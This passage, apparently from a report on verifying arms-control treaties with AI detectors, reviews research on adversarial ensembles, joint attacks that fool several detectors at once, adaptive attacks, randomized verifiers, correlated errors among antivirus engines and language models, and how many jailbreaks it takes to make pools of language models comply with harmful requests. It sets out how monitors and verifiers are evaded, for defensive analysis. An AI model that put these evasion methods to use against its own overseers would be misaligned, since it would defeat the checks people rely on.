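Smoothness also has a drawback, according to *LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024), which studied a related property called the Lipschitz constant, L. This is the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. A model with a small L is harder to fool because small alterations to the input have little effect on its output. *LOTOS* limited L layer by layer in ensembles of three ResNet-18s, which are larger networks than the ResNet-20. Tightening the limit made each model more resistant to attacks, but a larger share of the attacks that still fooled one model also fooled the others.

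A short argument makes this plausible. If L limits how fast each model's loss can change, an attack of size ε changes each loss by at most Lε. The gap between two models' losses on the attacked input is then at most

2Lε + (the gap on the unaltered input).

As L shrinks, two models that perform equally well on ordinary inputs must also perform more alike on attacked ones. This doesn't prove that transfer must rise, since the attack may fail on both models, but transfer did rise in the measurements. A later dissertation, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025), treats the same effect as an advantage, because a method for making a model forget part of its training data works better when adversarial examples transfer to a retrained model.

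*TRS* limits the joint miss rate under attack, while *LOTOS* measures the transfer rate, which is why they seem to give opposite advice. Suppose an attack fools detector A on 90% of violations and half of those also fool detector B. The transfer rate is then 50% and the joint miss rate is 45%. A tighter limit on L might reduce A's miss rate to 40% and raise the transfer rate to 80%. The joint miss rate would fall to 32%, but an inspector who looked only at transfer rates would reject the better pair.

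The LOTOS method tries to keep the robustness without the similarity. Each layer of a network responds most strongly to changes in certain directions, and an attacker gets the largest effect by pushing along them. Let v_A and v_B be the directions to which corresponding layers f_A and f_B of two models respond most. The penalty for that pair of layers is

max(0, |f_A(v_B)| − m) + max(0, |f_B(v_A)| − m),

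where m is the largest response that training tolerates. The method feeds each layer the direction to which the other is most sensitive and penalises a strong response. The full version compares several directions per layer, but the team showed that one is enough for convolutional layers.

LOTOS reduced transfer by about 20%, although each model became slightly less robust than with the limit on L alone. The benefit was greatest in large ensembles. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks built on separately trained models.

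| Training | One model | Three models | Nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.1% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Limit on L only | 26.2% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
| LOTOS | | 32.2% | 45.1% |

The first two rows suggest that adding more classifiers of the same kind does little to improve safety. Going from one ordinary model to nine raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, whereas going from three to nine with LOTOS raised it by 13 points. However, these ensembles combined the models' outputs, and an inspector who acts on any single alarm might gain more from extra models.

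LOTOS helped less in another test, which used three ResNet-18s. Their accuracy under attack was 30.3% with ordinary training, 35.2% with the limit on L and 36.3% with LOTOS. Adding LOTOS to *TRS* raised accuracy under attack from 30.8% to 41.5% but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 94.4% to 92.7%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, the same combination lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by six points.

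### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent methods combine diversity with adversarial training. In collaborative ensemble adversarial training, which Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning from Peers*, each sub-model concentrates on the examples that divide the others. When sub-model a trains on an attacked input x′, the method adds the penalty

exp(μ |p_b − p_c|) × |f_a(x′) − f_a(x)|²,

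where p_b and p_c are the probabilities that the other two sub-models give to the right label, and f_a is the prediction of a. The penalty discourages a from changing its answer under attack, most of all when b and c disagree, because its vote may then decide the outcome. A similar term covers unaltered inputs.

Li and colleagues compared their method with the four earlier ones and two more recent ones, FASTEN and LAFED, in ensembles of three ResNet-20s. The attacker had full access and a budget of about 0.03. All the ensembles also used adversarial training, so even ADP does fairly well here. PGD is a standard attack that takes repeated steps along the gradient, and AutoAttack is a stronger combination of several attacks.

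| Method | Unaltered photographs | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.2% | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| GAL | 79.6% | 42.6% | 34.7% |
| TRS | 80.4% | 45.7% | 39.1% |
| DVERGE | 85.4% | 48.7% | 44.3% |
| LAFED | 86.9% | 49.2% | 46.0% |
| FASTEN | 81.2% | 51.4% | 47.7% |
| Collaborative training | 85.7% | 59.3% | 51.8% |

Collaboration accounts for little of that lead. When Li and colleagues removed both their penalties and kept only the adversarial training, their ensemble still scored 56.4% under PGD, more than any of the six rivals. Weighting examples by disagreement added less than one percentage point. On this evidence, an inspectorate would gain more from training its ensemble on attacks against the whole ensemble than from using any of the earlier diversity penalties.

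*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) instead trains its sub-models separately. Each sub-model learns from photographs with a different amount of random noise added. The sub-models learn from a teacher network's probabilities rather than plain labels, and a setting called temperature controls how even those probabilities are. To classify an input, the ensemble adds fresh noise to it many times and returns the most common verdict.

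This procedure allows a mathematical guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the ensemble gives the same answer on at least a share p of the noisy copies, no alteration smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the verdict, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 1 and p = 84%, R is about 1. The guarantee covers every attack within that distance, including ones that nobody has invented yet, though an ensemble can only estimate p by sampling and so gives the guarantee with high confidence rather than certainty.

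However, few inputs can be certified to a large radius. With σ = 1, the ensemble was correct and certifiably safe to a radius of 1 on 20% of CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 16% for SWEEN, an earlier ensemble of the same type, and 11% for a single network. Sadig and colleagues also attacked one sub-model at a time, changing each pixel by at most 0.03. These attacks succeeded across the ensemble 46% of the time, compared with 60.1% for SWEEN. They succeeded 48.3% of the time against a version without the varied noise, which also used a different voting rule, so varying the noise probably contributed little.

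### Verifiers that rivals build apart

A single inspectorate could use any of these methods on its own ensemble, because it owns all the sub-models. Rival governments could not easily do so, since most of the methods compare the sub-models at every step of training. The next table lists what each government would have to reveal.

| Method | What a party reveals to the others during training |
|---|---|
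| ADP | Its model's predictions on every shared example |
| GAL and TRS | Its model's gradients on every shared example |
| DVERGE | Inputs altered to mislead its own model |
| LOTOS, first layer only | The direction to which its model's first layer is most sensitive |
| Collaborative training | Its model's confidence on every example, and gradients for building the attacks |
| CEAR | Nothing, if the parties agree on noise levels and train their own teachers |

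DVERGE shows the difficulty most clearly. A government could keep its weights secret and share only the altered inputs, which a rival could use even with a different architecture. But those inputs are close to a list of ways to evade the verifier, and the verifier is supposed to inspect the government that receives them. Sharing gradients is hardly safer, because an attacker can use them to work out which way to change an input. A neutral laboratory could train all the verifiers together and keep these details from both sides, but a mistake in its data or code could then make all the verifiers fail together.

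LOTOS reduced transfer in ensembles of three different architectures even when it compared only their first layers, which all read the same input. Two governments could therefore exchange one direction each instead of their models, though they would have to repeat the exchange as the layers changed during training. Or one government could finish its verifier first and disclose its direction, and the other could train around it. Nobody seems to have tested either arrangement between separate organisations, and disclosing even one direction would give an attacker some information.

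Each party can smooth its own model or limit its Lipschitz constant without exchanging anything, although *LOTOS* suggests that the resulting models may share more of their remaining weaknesses. A party can also train its verifier on attacks against several surrogates that it builds itself. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), a benchmark of programs that recognise faked images, found that training on a wider range of surrogates and attacks improved resistance but did not fully make up for differences between the training data and the data the detector later received.

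The parties could also agree beforehand to make different choices. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) tested how much such choices help when the models are not trained jointly. They found the smallest number of altered inputs that together fool a given share of a pool of models, and divided it by the size of the pool to get a score. If one input fools 17 models in a pool of 20, the score for 85% of the pool is 1/20, or 0.05. If each of the 17 needs its own input, the score is 17/20, or 0.85.

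One experiment compared three pools of digit classifiers. The models in the first pool differed only in their random starting points, those in the second also differed in training data and procedure, and those in the third differed in architecture as well. The third pool scored substantially higher than the other two, and it kept its lead as the budget grew. Classifying digits is an easy task, and these pools contained no detectors of hidden workloads, but governments could make similar choices about training data, procedure and architecture without revealing anything about their finished models.

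The same team also found that training on one teacher's labels can make a pool less diverse. They took 20 models from the most varied pool and trained them further on 240,000 images labelled by a single teacher network. Fooling 85% of the models then took far fewer attacks. Attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before, so testing each model separately would not have revealed the change. Pools of language models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus also scored lower on diversity than the pools they came from. Two governments could lose the diversity between their verifiers in the same way, without sharing any code, if they used CEAR with the same teacher or labelled their power recordings with the same commercial model.

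## Does diversity hold against an attacker who targets every classifier?

A transfer rate measures how often an attack built against one classifier also fools another. A violator who can obtain or imitate several verifiers can do better by attacking them jointly. A joint attack can succeed even when very few attacks transfer between classifiers, as it did against the DVERGE ensemble.

### What each extra classifier costs the attacker

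Linear classifiers show how this can happen. Take n detectors that all have the same margin m and the same gradient norm g, and whose gradients are all perpendicular. To fool one of them, the attacker steps a distance m/g against its gradient. The step leaves every other score where it was, so the transfer rate is zero. But for the same reason, the steps against different detectors do not get in each other's way. The attacker can add them together, and by Pythagoras's theorem the smallest change that fools all n has length

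√n · m/g.

With the margin of 1 and norm of 2 used earlier, an attacker needs a step of 0.5 to fool one detector, 0.71 to fool two and 1 to fool four. Using four detectors instead of one therefore only doubles the required step, even when the transfer rate between them is zero.

If two detectors have gradients with cosine c, the best joint step runs halfway between the two directions and has length

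(m/g) · √(2/(1 + c)).

If every pair among n detectors has a cosine of c, the same geometry shows that the smallest perturbation that fools them all has length (m/g) · √(n/(1 + (n − 1)c)). The table gives this length as a multiple of the length needed to fool one detector.

| Detectors | Cosine 0 | Cosine 0.25 | Cosine 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.51 | 1.26 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.73 | 1.34 |
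| 100 | 10 | 1.97 | 1.41 |

If every pair of detectors has the same positive cosine c, the perturbation needed to fool them all levels off, as detectors are added, at 1/√c times the size needed to fool one. With a cosine of 0.25, fooling even a million detectors takes a perturbation less than twice as large as fooling one.

Negative cosines are much more useful to the inspector. With two detectors, a cosine of −0.5 means the attacker needs a change twice as large as for one detector, and a cosine of −0.98 means a change ten times as large. The required change grows without limit as c approaches −1. In larger groups, the cosines can be less negative for the same effect. Ten detectors with a cosine of −0.1 between every pair also require a change ten times as large as one detector does. Since good detectors can't oppose each other completely, the ideal is a set in which only stopping the violation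 lowers every score.

Some real detectors have classifiers with exactly perpendicular gradients. In *D4* (2022), a system for recognising faked images, each classifier uses a separate set of the image's frequencies. A change to one classifier's input therefore can't affect another, so the argument holds even if the classifiers aren't linear. If the smallest changes that fool them separately have lengths d₁, d₂ and so on, the smallest change that fools them all has length √(d₁² + d₂² + …).

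The result also depends on how we measure the attacker's effort. Most image experiments limit the largest change to any one pixel. Under that limit, fooling several classifiers that read separate pixels requires no larger a change than fooling the hardest one. If we instead add up the effort spent on each classifier, fooling n equally hard classifiers takes n times as much effort as fooling one. A violator who needs extra computing time to hide each trace may be closer to this second case. Separate sensors likewise add the most protection when hiding a trace from one makes the violation more visible to another, and much less when the violator can evade each one separately.

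### Joint attacks on trained classifiers

In *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, Perdomo and Singer (2019) tested something close to the perpendicular case. They trained five linear classifiers to tell the digits 0, 1 and 2 apart, each using only a random quarter of the pixels. They then attacked 100 images that all five classified correctly. Attacks aimed at a single classifier never fooled all five, and almost never did even with about 30 times the budget. A joint attack with the original budget fooled all five on 70% of the images.

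They repeated the test on five ImageNet networks of different designs. The joint miss rate, meaning the share of photographs on which the attack fooled all five, was 1% for the best attack on a single network and 64% for the joint attack.

A pair of more dissimilar models did no better. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) combined a vision transformer and a large convolutional network in an ensemble that picked one of the two at random for each image. On ImageNet, 26.3% of the images altered to fool the transformer also fooled the convolutional network, and 13.5% transferred the other way. An attack on the transformer alone should therefore succeed against the ensemble about 63% of the time, the average of 100% and 26.3%. Their joint attack succeeded 91.8% of the time. The success rates against the two models must then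 add up to 183.6%, so at least 83.6% of the images fooled both, whereas an inspector relying on the transfer rates would have expected about a quarter at most.

### Ensemble defences under adaptive attack

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. One test, which resembles a panel of verifiers from different countries, combined three detectors of altered images that separate teams had designed on different principles. An image was rejected if any of the three raised an alarm. An attacker who knew about all three could still get images past them. The average change needed rose from 0.11 for an undefended network to 0.18, which is still too small for a person to see. The attacker had to fool the network as well as the three detectors. Fooling four perpendicular linear classifiers would have required twice the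 change needed for one, but the actual increase was about 60%.

He et al. also measured transfer between the detectors. Over 90% of the images built to evade either of the first two also evaded the third, so adding it helped little. Only about a fifth of the images built to evade the third also evaded the others. A second defence used 21 networks, most of which specialised in particular groups of digits, on the theory that no attack could fool all the specialists. This made the attack 81% harder, but it still succeeded on every image.

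By 2020 most researchers were testing their defences against attacks adapted to them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences and broke them all. Three were ensembles, including the one that Pang and colleagues had trained with ADP, the penalty that makes sub-models disagree about the wrong labels.

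| Ensemble | How its sub-models differ | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | They rank the wrong labels differently | 48.4% at a budget of 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
| Error-correcting codes | Each learns a different two-way grouping of the labels | 57% at 0.031 | under 5% at 0.031 |
| EMPIR | Each computes with a different numerical precision | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |

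In the EMPIR row, the ensemble appeared to do better at a budget of 0.1 than it really did at a third of that, so the original attack must have been weak. ADP's original results were also suspicious, because it appeared more robust than a leading network trained directly on adversarial examples. Its original testers had stopped their attacks too early and had used several that were nearly the same. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to correct these results, but they had to study each defence separately, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

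*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets out what a fair test requires. The attacker must know how the defence works and design the attack after the defence is final. If the defender then changes anything, the test has to start again. Testers should also count the detector as failing on an input if any of the attacks fools it. If two attacks each fool a detector on a different 30% of inputs, the detector fails on 60%. A treaty body would therefore have to repeat its tests whenever a government retrained its detector, and it would need testers with a real incentive to break the whole set of detectors.

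Li and colleagues' collaboratively trained ensemble was more robust to AutoAttack, but AutoAttack is a standard package not designed for that ensemble.

### Counting the attacks that a pool needs

A joint attack may fail to fool every classifier in a pool and still fool most of them. In their October 2026 study, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore count how many attacks it takes to fool a chosen share of the pool. The score described earlier, systemic adversarial robustness (SAR), is the smallest number of altered inputs that together fool that share, divided by the pool's size. If no set of inputs fools that share, the score is 1.

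Finding the smallest number of inputs exactly is impractical, because it is a version of the set-cover problem, in which one looks for the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Here the items are models, and each altered input stands for the set of models it fools. The researchers use a greedy estimate:

1. Search for one input that fools as many of the models as possible.
2. Cross off the models it fools.
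3. Search again using only the models that remain.
4. Stop when the chosen share of the pool has been crossed off, and count the inputs.

The count can be too high but never too low, because the inputs found together fool every model. It can be too high because the search missed an input that fools more models, or because the greedy method chose poorly among the inputs it had. Suppose one input fools models 1, 2 and 3, another fools 4, 5 and 6, and a third fools 2, 3, 4 and 5. The greedy method picks the third first because it fools four models, then needs both of the others to cover models 1 and 6. It counts three inputs, although the first two would be enough.

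If every search found the best input available, the estimate for all eight models of a pool could be at most about three times the true number. But nobody can tell how close a search has come to the best input. A low score proves that the pool shares weaknesses, but a high score may only be the result of a poor attack, so an inspector could trust a pool whose models share weaknesses.

In the digit experiment described earlier, all three pools averaged between 98.0% and 99.2% accuracy on unaltered digits, so ordinary testing would hardly have shown that the most varied pool needed the most attacks.

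The researchers next studied language models and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. They trained every model in two pools on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, then trained the resulting models on outputs of Claude Opus 4.6. For each of 100 harmful requests, they estimated how many different attacks it took to make the models comply. The table gives the averages.

| Pool | Models to fool | Original | After the first teacher | After the second teacher |
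|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models | All | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models | Half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Six models | All | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models | Half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

The original pools were only partly diverse. The eight models in the larger pool came from five developers, but three were versions of Qwen and two were versions of Nemotron. The smaller pool had five Qwen models and one Llama model. Its lower diversity may be why it needed fewer attacks per model even before any shared training.

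In the larger pool, most of the fall came from the first teacher, and in the smaller pool, most came from the second. Since DeepSeek-R1 always came first, the results cannot separate the effect of a particular teacher from the effect of more training. Distillation may also have made each model easier to attack on its own, which would lower the count without making the models more alike. In a third pool of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3% while the SAR score for 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%, so individual weakening is probably only part of the explanation. Giving every model a different teacher would be a good way to find out how much sharing a teacher contributes.

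If inspectorates act on any alarm, a violator who sends the same input to eight detectors must fool all eight. Averages of around four attacks don't rule this out, because one attack could still have been enough for some requests, and a violator can choose his case. If he submits his records to each inspectorate separately, he could instead send each one a version made for its own detector, and a handful of versions would do. Inspectorates can prevent this by comparing digital fingerprints of the files they receive.

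### Secrecy and limits on queries

All these joint attacks assume that the attacker can examine the models. Mahmood and colleagues also tested their pair against attackers who could not. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attacker had all the training data and could query the pair and train a substitute model on its answers. The pair classified 57% of the attacker's images correctly, compared with 26% under the joint attack with full access. Its accuracy was 26 percentage points higher than a single model's in the same test. In another test, the attacker had no substitute but could make 10,000 queries for each image. The pair's accuracy was between 32 and 73 points higher than a single model's, depending on the set of images.

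Secrecy therefore made a real difference, although some of the ensemble's advantage over a single model may come from choosing randomly between its two models, which makes its answers harder to learn from. The attacker also trained only one substitute. A government that knew the pair consisted of a transformer and a convolutional network could build one of each and attack both. Attacks have also improved since 2021, and the best one in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark usually transferred between these two kinds of network without any queries.

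Limits on queries may be easier to maintain than secrecy. An online service answers millions of queries, far more than the 800 that Papernot and colleagues needed to build a substitute for Amazon's classifier. But a treaty verifier can give the inspected government only the verdicts that lead to action and withhold the scores behind them. This protection disappears if the government obtains a working copy, for example while vetting the device.

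### Choosing the verifier at random

An inspectorate could also pick one of its detectors at random for each inspection, without revealing the choice in advance. Suppose it has four detectors and a violator's disguise fools three of them. A random choice misses him 75% of the time, while running all four and acting on any alarm would catch him every time. Random choice can never catch more than running every detector, but it takes less work and raises fewer false alarms. It also works better over repeated inspections, because with a new draw each time, the same disguise would survive ten inspections only about 6% of the time. Neither method catches a disguise that fools all four detectors.

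Early experiments overstated how well random selection resists attack. One method, which chose at random between two networks, seemed to improve accuracy under attack by about 15 percentage points over a single adversarially trained network. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that this gain came from how the method was tested, and that under an attack suited to random selection, the pair was less accurate than the single network.

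The linear example shows how the usual test, which attacks the average of the two detectors, can miss a successful attack. The detectors have perpendicular gradients of norm 2 and a margin of 1 each, and the attacker has a budget of 0.6. A step halfway between the gradients lowers each score by only 0.85, less than the margin, so the test counts the attack as a failure. But a step of 0.6 aimed at one detector lowers its score by 1.2 and fools it, so the attacker gets past a detector chosen at random half the time. If the gradients are exactly opposite, their average is zero and gives no direction for an attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag warn that training sub-models to have dissimilar gradients can therefore inflate the results of such a test without making the ensemble safer.

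A follow-up, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), derives the conditions under which random selection helps and a way to find the best selection probabilities. In the simplest case, the defender chooses between two detectors with equal probability. If the attacker can fool either detector but not both with the same input, random selection halves the attacker's success rate. If one input can fool both, random selection makes no difference. If the attacker can fool only one detector, the defender would do better to use the other every time.

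Perdomo and Singer treat the contest as a game in which the defender picks a classifier at random and the attacker also picks an input at random. Against the best mix of inputs they found, the most resistant of the five digit classifiers was right only 16.8% of the time on average, and the most resistant ImageNet network 24.2%. Against a single joint input, the figures were 30% and 36%. The mixed attack doesn't help against an inspector who runs every classifier, since each input still has to fool all of them.

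Some verifiers randomize the classifier itself, as CEAR does when it adds fresh noise to each input. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that this can help an attacker who can retry. If a classifier catches a particular input with probability p each time, it catches all N attempts with probability p^N. At 95%, it catches 20 attempts in a row only 36% of the time. A classifier that always uses the same noise gives the same answer to the same input, so repeating the input gains the attacker nothing.

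They also found that fixed noise usually protects about as well as fresh noise. The exception was a defence that cleans images before classifying them. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise but 67% with a single fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns recovered most of the difference.

Lucas and colleagues assume that attempts take little effort and carry no risk. In a treaty inspection, one failed attempt may expose the violation, and the violator has to pass every time, so randomness puts him at a disadvantage. Randomness helps him if operators can submit records for approval in advance and resubmit them after a refusal without penalty. An inspectorate could reasonably use fresh randomness in its inspections and a fixed classifier for advance approvals.

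## Do separate developers produce separate errors?

Rival governments would probably get their verifiers from different developers, even if no one planned it. A joint attack is the hardest test of such a set, but it doesn't show how often competing products make the same errors on ordinary cases. If they often do, a violator may not need an attack, because he can look for an ordinary case that every product gets wrong.

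### Rival antivirus engines

Dozens of antivirus companies compete to detect the same kind of threat, malware. In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) used 1,599 malicious programs that decoy computers had collected over about six months in 2008. They sent each program to the scanning engines of 32 antivirus products every day for up to 30 days, for a total of almost 48,000 tests per engine. The engines relied on signatures, which are patterns that a company writes to recognise known malware.

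The team excluded six engines that missed more than 10% of the tests, because nobody would sensibly buy them and including them would have exaggerated the benefit of adding a second product. None of the other 26 engines caught everything, but a quarter of the possible pairs and half of the possible groups of three did. The worst single engine missed between 1% and 10% of the tests, while the worst pair missed less than 1%.

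Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013), in *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?*, repeated the study with 922 malicious programs from August 2012 and the best 35 of 42 engines. They found a smaller benefit from diversity.

| | Programs from 2008 | Programs from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Engines compared | 26 | 35 |
| Pairs that caught everything | 25% | under 12% |
| Groups of three that caught everything | 52% | under 24% |
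| Most engines to miss one program on the same day | 14 | 31 |

The last row explains most of the difference. If 31 of the 35 engines missed a program, so did all 465 pairs drawn from those 31, out of 595 possible pairs. That one program therefore prevented 78% of the pairs from getting a perfect score. The average engine missed only about 0.3% of the tests, and if engines erred independently at that rate, 31 of them would almost never miss the same program. So the engines shared few misses on most malware but a great many on one or two programs, which are the ones a violator would want to find.

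A second engine also had benefits that a simple miss rate doesn't measure. Companies wrote signatures for a new program on different days, so a computer with several engines was exposed only until the quickest company had finished. Another company's engine could also compensate when an update made one engine worse, as sometimes happened. In 2012, for example, one engine stopped recognising 139 programs it had previously caught.

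Neither study included harmless files. An engine that flagged everything would have scored perfectly, so the results don't measure how many false alarms the extra engines add. The companies were also not fully separate, because the service that ran the engines passes every sample it receives to all of them. If governments similarly pooled examples of detected violations, each detector would probably catch more, but the violations that still got through might be more alike. The programs in these studies were also spreading across the internet at large, and nobody had built them to get past this particular set of engines.

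### Deepfake detectors under attack

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* adds a deliberate attacker. It tests five detectors of faked face images, which separate research groups designed between 2017 and 2023. The detectors look for different traces of forgery. For example, one examines distortions in the image's frequencies, and another looks for fine-grained noise. The attacker develops an altered image on one detector, changing each pixel value by at most 9 on a scale of 0 to 255, then tests it on the same detector or another one. FGSM is a one-step version of the PGD attack, and FPBA was designed to fool detectors of faked images. The table gives the share of altered images that the detector misjudged.

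| Images and detector attacked | FGSM | FPBA | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images, same detector | 71.7% | 85.8% | 99.6% |
| Familiar images, another detector | 56.5% | 59.9% | 89.8% |
| Unfamiliar images, same detector | 48.4% | 45.5% | 65.1% |
| Unfamiliar images, another detector | 49.2% | 51.5% | 66.7% |

On familiar images, switching to a detector from another group lowered the attacker's success rate by 10 to 26 percentage points. Under the strongest attack, nine in ten images still evaded detection. The detectors shared largely the same weakness, even though different groups had designed them to look for different traces. However, one team trained all five detectors on the same images, so the experiment varies their design but not their training data.

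The two rows for unfamiliar images don't fill that gap, although the benchmark describes them as cases where attacker and defender have different data. All the detectors in those rows were trained on the original collection, and only the test images came from elsewhere. The attacker succeeds less often on unfamiliar images, but this doesn't show that attacks fail to transfer, because the drop is even larger when he attacks the detector he already has. The detectors were also much worse at judging unaltered images when those were unfamiliar, and the benchmark counts every misjudged image as a success for the attacker. It is still unknown how often attacks would transfer between detectors whose owners had each collected their own examples.

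Training on altered images from all three attacks and all five designs cut the attacks' average success rate against another detector from 69% to 6% on familiar images, but barely changed it on unfamiliar ones (56% before and 57% after). Similarly, a government's detector could do well on the government's own collection of disguised workloads but poorly at a new data centre.

### Language models that give the same wrong answer

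An AI auditor that reads documents, code and logs would probably be a general-purpose language model, and only a few companies make the best ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by HuggingFace, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

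When two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on HuggingFace's leaderboard, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Helm the figures were 60% and 33%. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An inspectorate that bought both, thinking they were unrelated, would have had something close to two copies of the same verifier.

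On the Helm leaderboard, after controlling for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy had a much larger effect. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy agreed 60% of the time, and two that were each one standard deviation more accurate agreed 74% of the time. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, the effects were closer in size. A shared company added 7 points, a shared base architecture 8, and the same increase in both models' accuracy about 5. The developer therefore makes some difference, but on both leaderboards models from different developers agreed far more often than they would by chance.

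These percentages don't carry over directly to a verifier that answers only "compliant" or "violation". If two such verifiers both misjudge a violation, they give the same wrong answer even if their errors are unrelated. An inspector needs to know how often both are wrong. Kim and colleagues' hiring experiment comes closer to measuring this. They had 20 language models rate résumés and assumed that each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose at random, all 20 would reject only 0.3% of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, all 20 rejected about 20%. Some of those applicants must have been poor candidates whom every firm was right to reject, so not all of the excess is shared error.

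### A measure of similarity

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that takes account of how often two models are wrong as well as which wrong answers they give. They call it chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. Let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that two models give to option o of a question. The observed agreement C is the average over all questions of

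Σ p₁(o) p₂(o),

where the sum runs over the options. This is how often the two would agree if each drew its answer according to its own probabilities. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and k the number of options. Two models with these accuracies and unrelated errors would agree at the rate

E = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1).

CAPA is then the excess agreement as a share of the largest possible excess:

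CAPA = (C − E)/(1 − E).

CAPA is 0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical and fully confident models, and negative for models that tend to err on different questions. If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and are always certain, their chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%. Observed agreement of 80% would then give a CAPA of about 0.42.

For two yes-or-no detectors with the same miss rate, CAPA equals the correlation ρ in the formula for joint misses. For example, if two detectors each miss 10% of violations and both miss the same 5.5%, they give the same verdict on 91% of violations. They would agree on 82% by chance, so CAPA is (91 − 82) / (100 − 82) = 0.5. An inspectorate could therefore measure CAPA on a set of known violations and use it as ρ in the formula.

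Goel and colleagues used the measure to study language models as judges. Nine models marked written answers from 39 models without seeing the right answers, and every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. The effect remained after the team controlled for the models' actual accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues found the same effect and explain that a judge passes a wrong answer if it would have given that answer itself. An AI auditor may therefore pass more faulty code or documents when a similar model has written them.

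Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues report that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. If so, two governments that each picked the best model available to them would tend to get models that make especially similar mistakes. Today's leading models are far more capable than any in these two studies, so it matters whether the trend is real.

### Wrong keys and tempting options

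Errors in the answer keys could explain part of this agreement. If the key to a question is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are marked wrong for the same answer. More accurate models will do this more often, so a few wrong keys would produce both the high agreement and its rise with accuracy, even if the models' real errors were unrelated.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that 5% of the answers in the key to a set of four-option questions are wrong, and that two equally accurate models make unrelated errors, spread evenly over the wrong options.

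| Questions each model really gets right | Apparent agreement when both are marked wrong | Apparent CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37% | 0.03 |
| 75% | 48% | 0.09 |
| 90% | 78% | 0.28 |

If the answer key had no errors, every row would show 33% and 0. Errors in the key make little difference for weak models, but they can make strong, independent models look closely related. This affects CAPA because its chance term depends on each model's measured accuracy, which falls when the key has errors.

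Kim and colleagues' résumé ratings have a similar problem. Each model's error is the distance between its rating and a human's, so any mistake by the human enters both models' errors. If the human's mistakes vary as much as each model's own, two models with unrelated mistakes will show a correlation of 0.5. The observed correlation averaged about 0.65. Kim and colleagues say that such ratings are subjective.

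None of this proves that wrong answer keys produced the trend. That would require counting how many are wrong. An easy check would be to have experts review the questions where the best models give the same answer, but it differs from the key.

People who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong answers plausible, so random choice among the wrong answers is an unrealistic baseline. If three quarters of each model's errors fall on the same tempting option and the rest divide evenly between the other two, two otherwise unconnected models will choose the same wrong answer 59% of the time when both err, almost exactly the figure for Helm. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and that more accurate models may prefer those answers.

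This explanation is less comforting for an inspector than the one about keys, because here the models really are wrong on the same questions. In treaty inspection, a disguise that looks innocent to any competent reader plays the same role as a tempting option. If the question itself is misleading, switching to another developer's model will not help much, and the inspector would do better to ask for different evidence.

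### Errors in generated code

Programs are a cleaner test because a computer can run them and compare the results with a reference. In 2026, two teams had language models write many versions of the same program, as Knight and Leveson had done with students.

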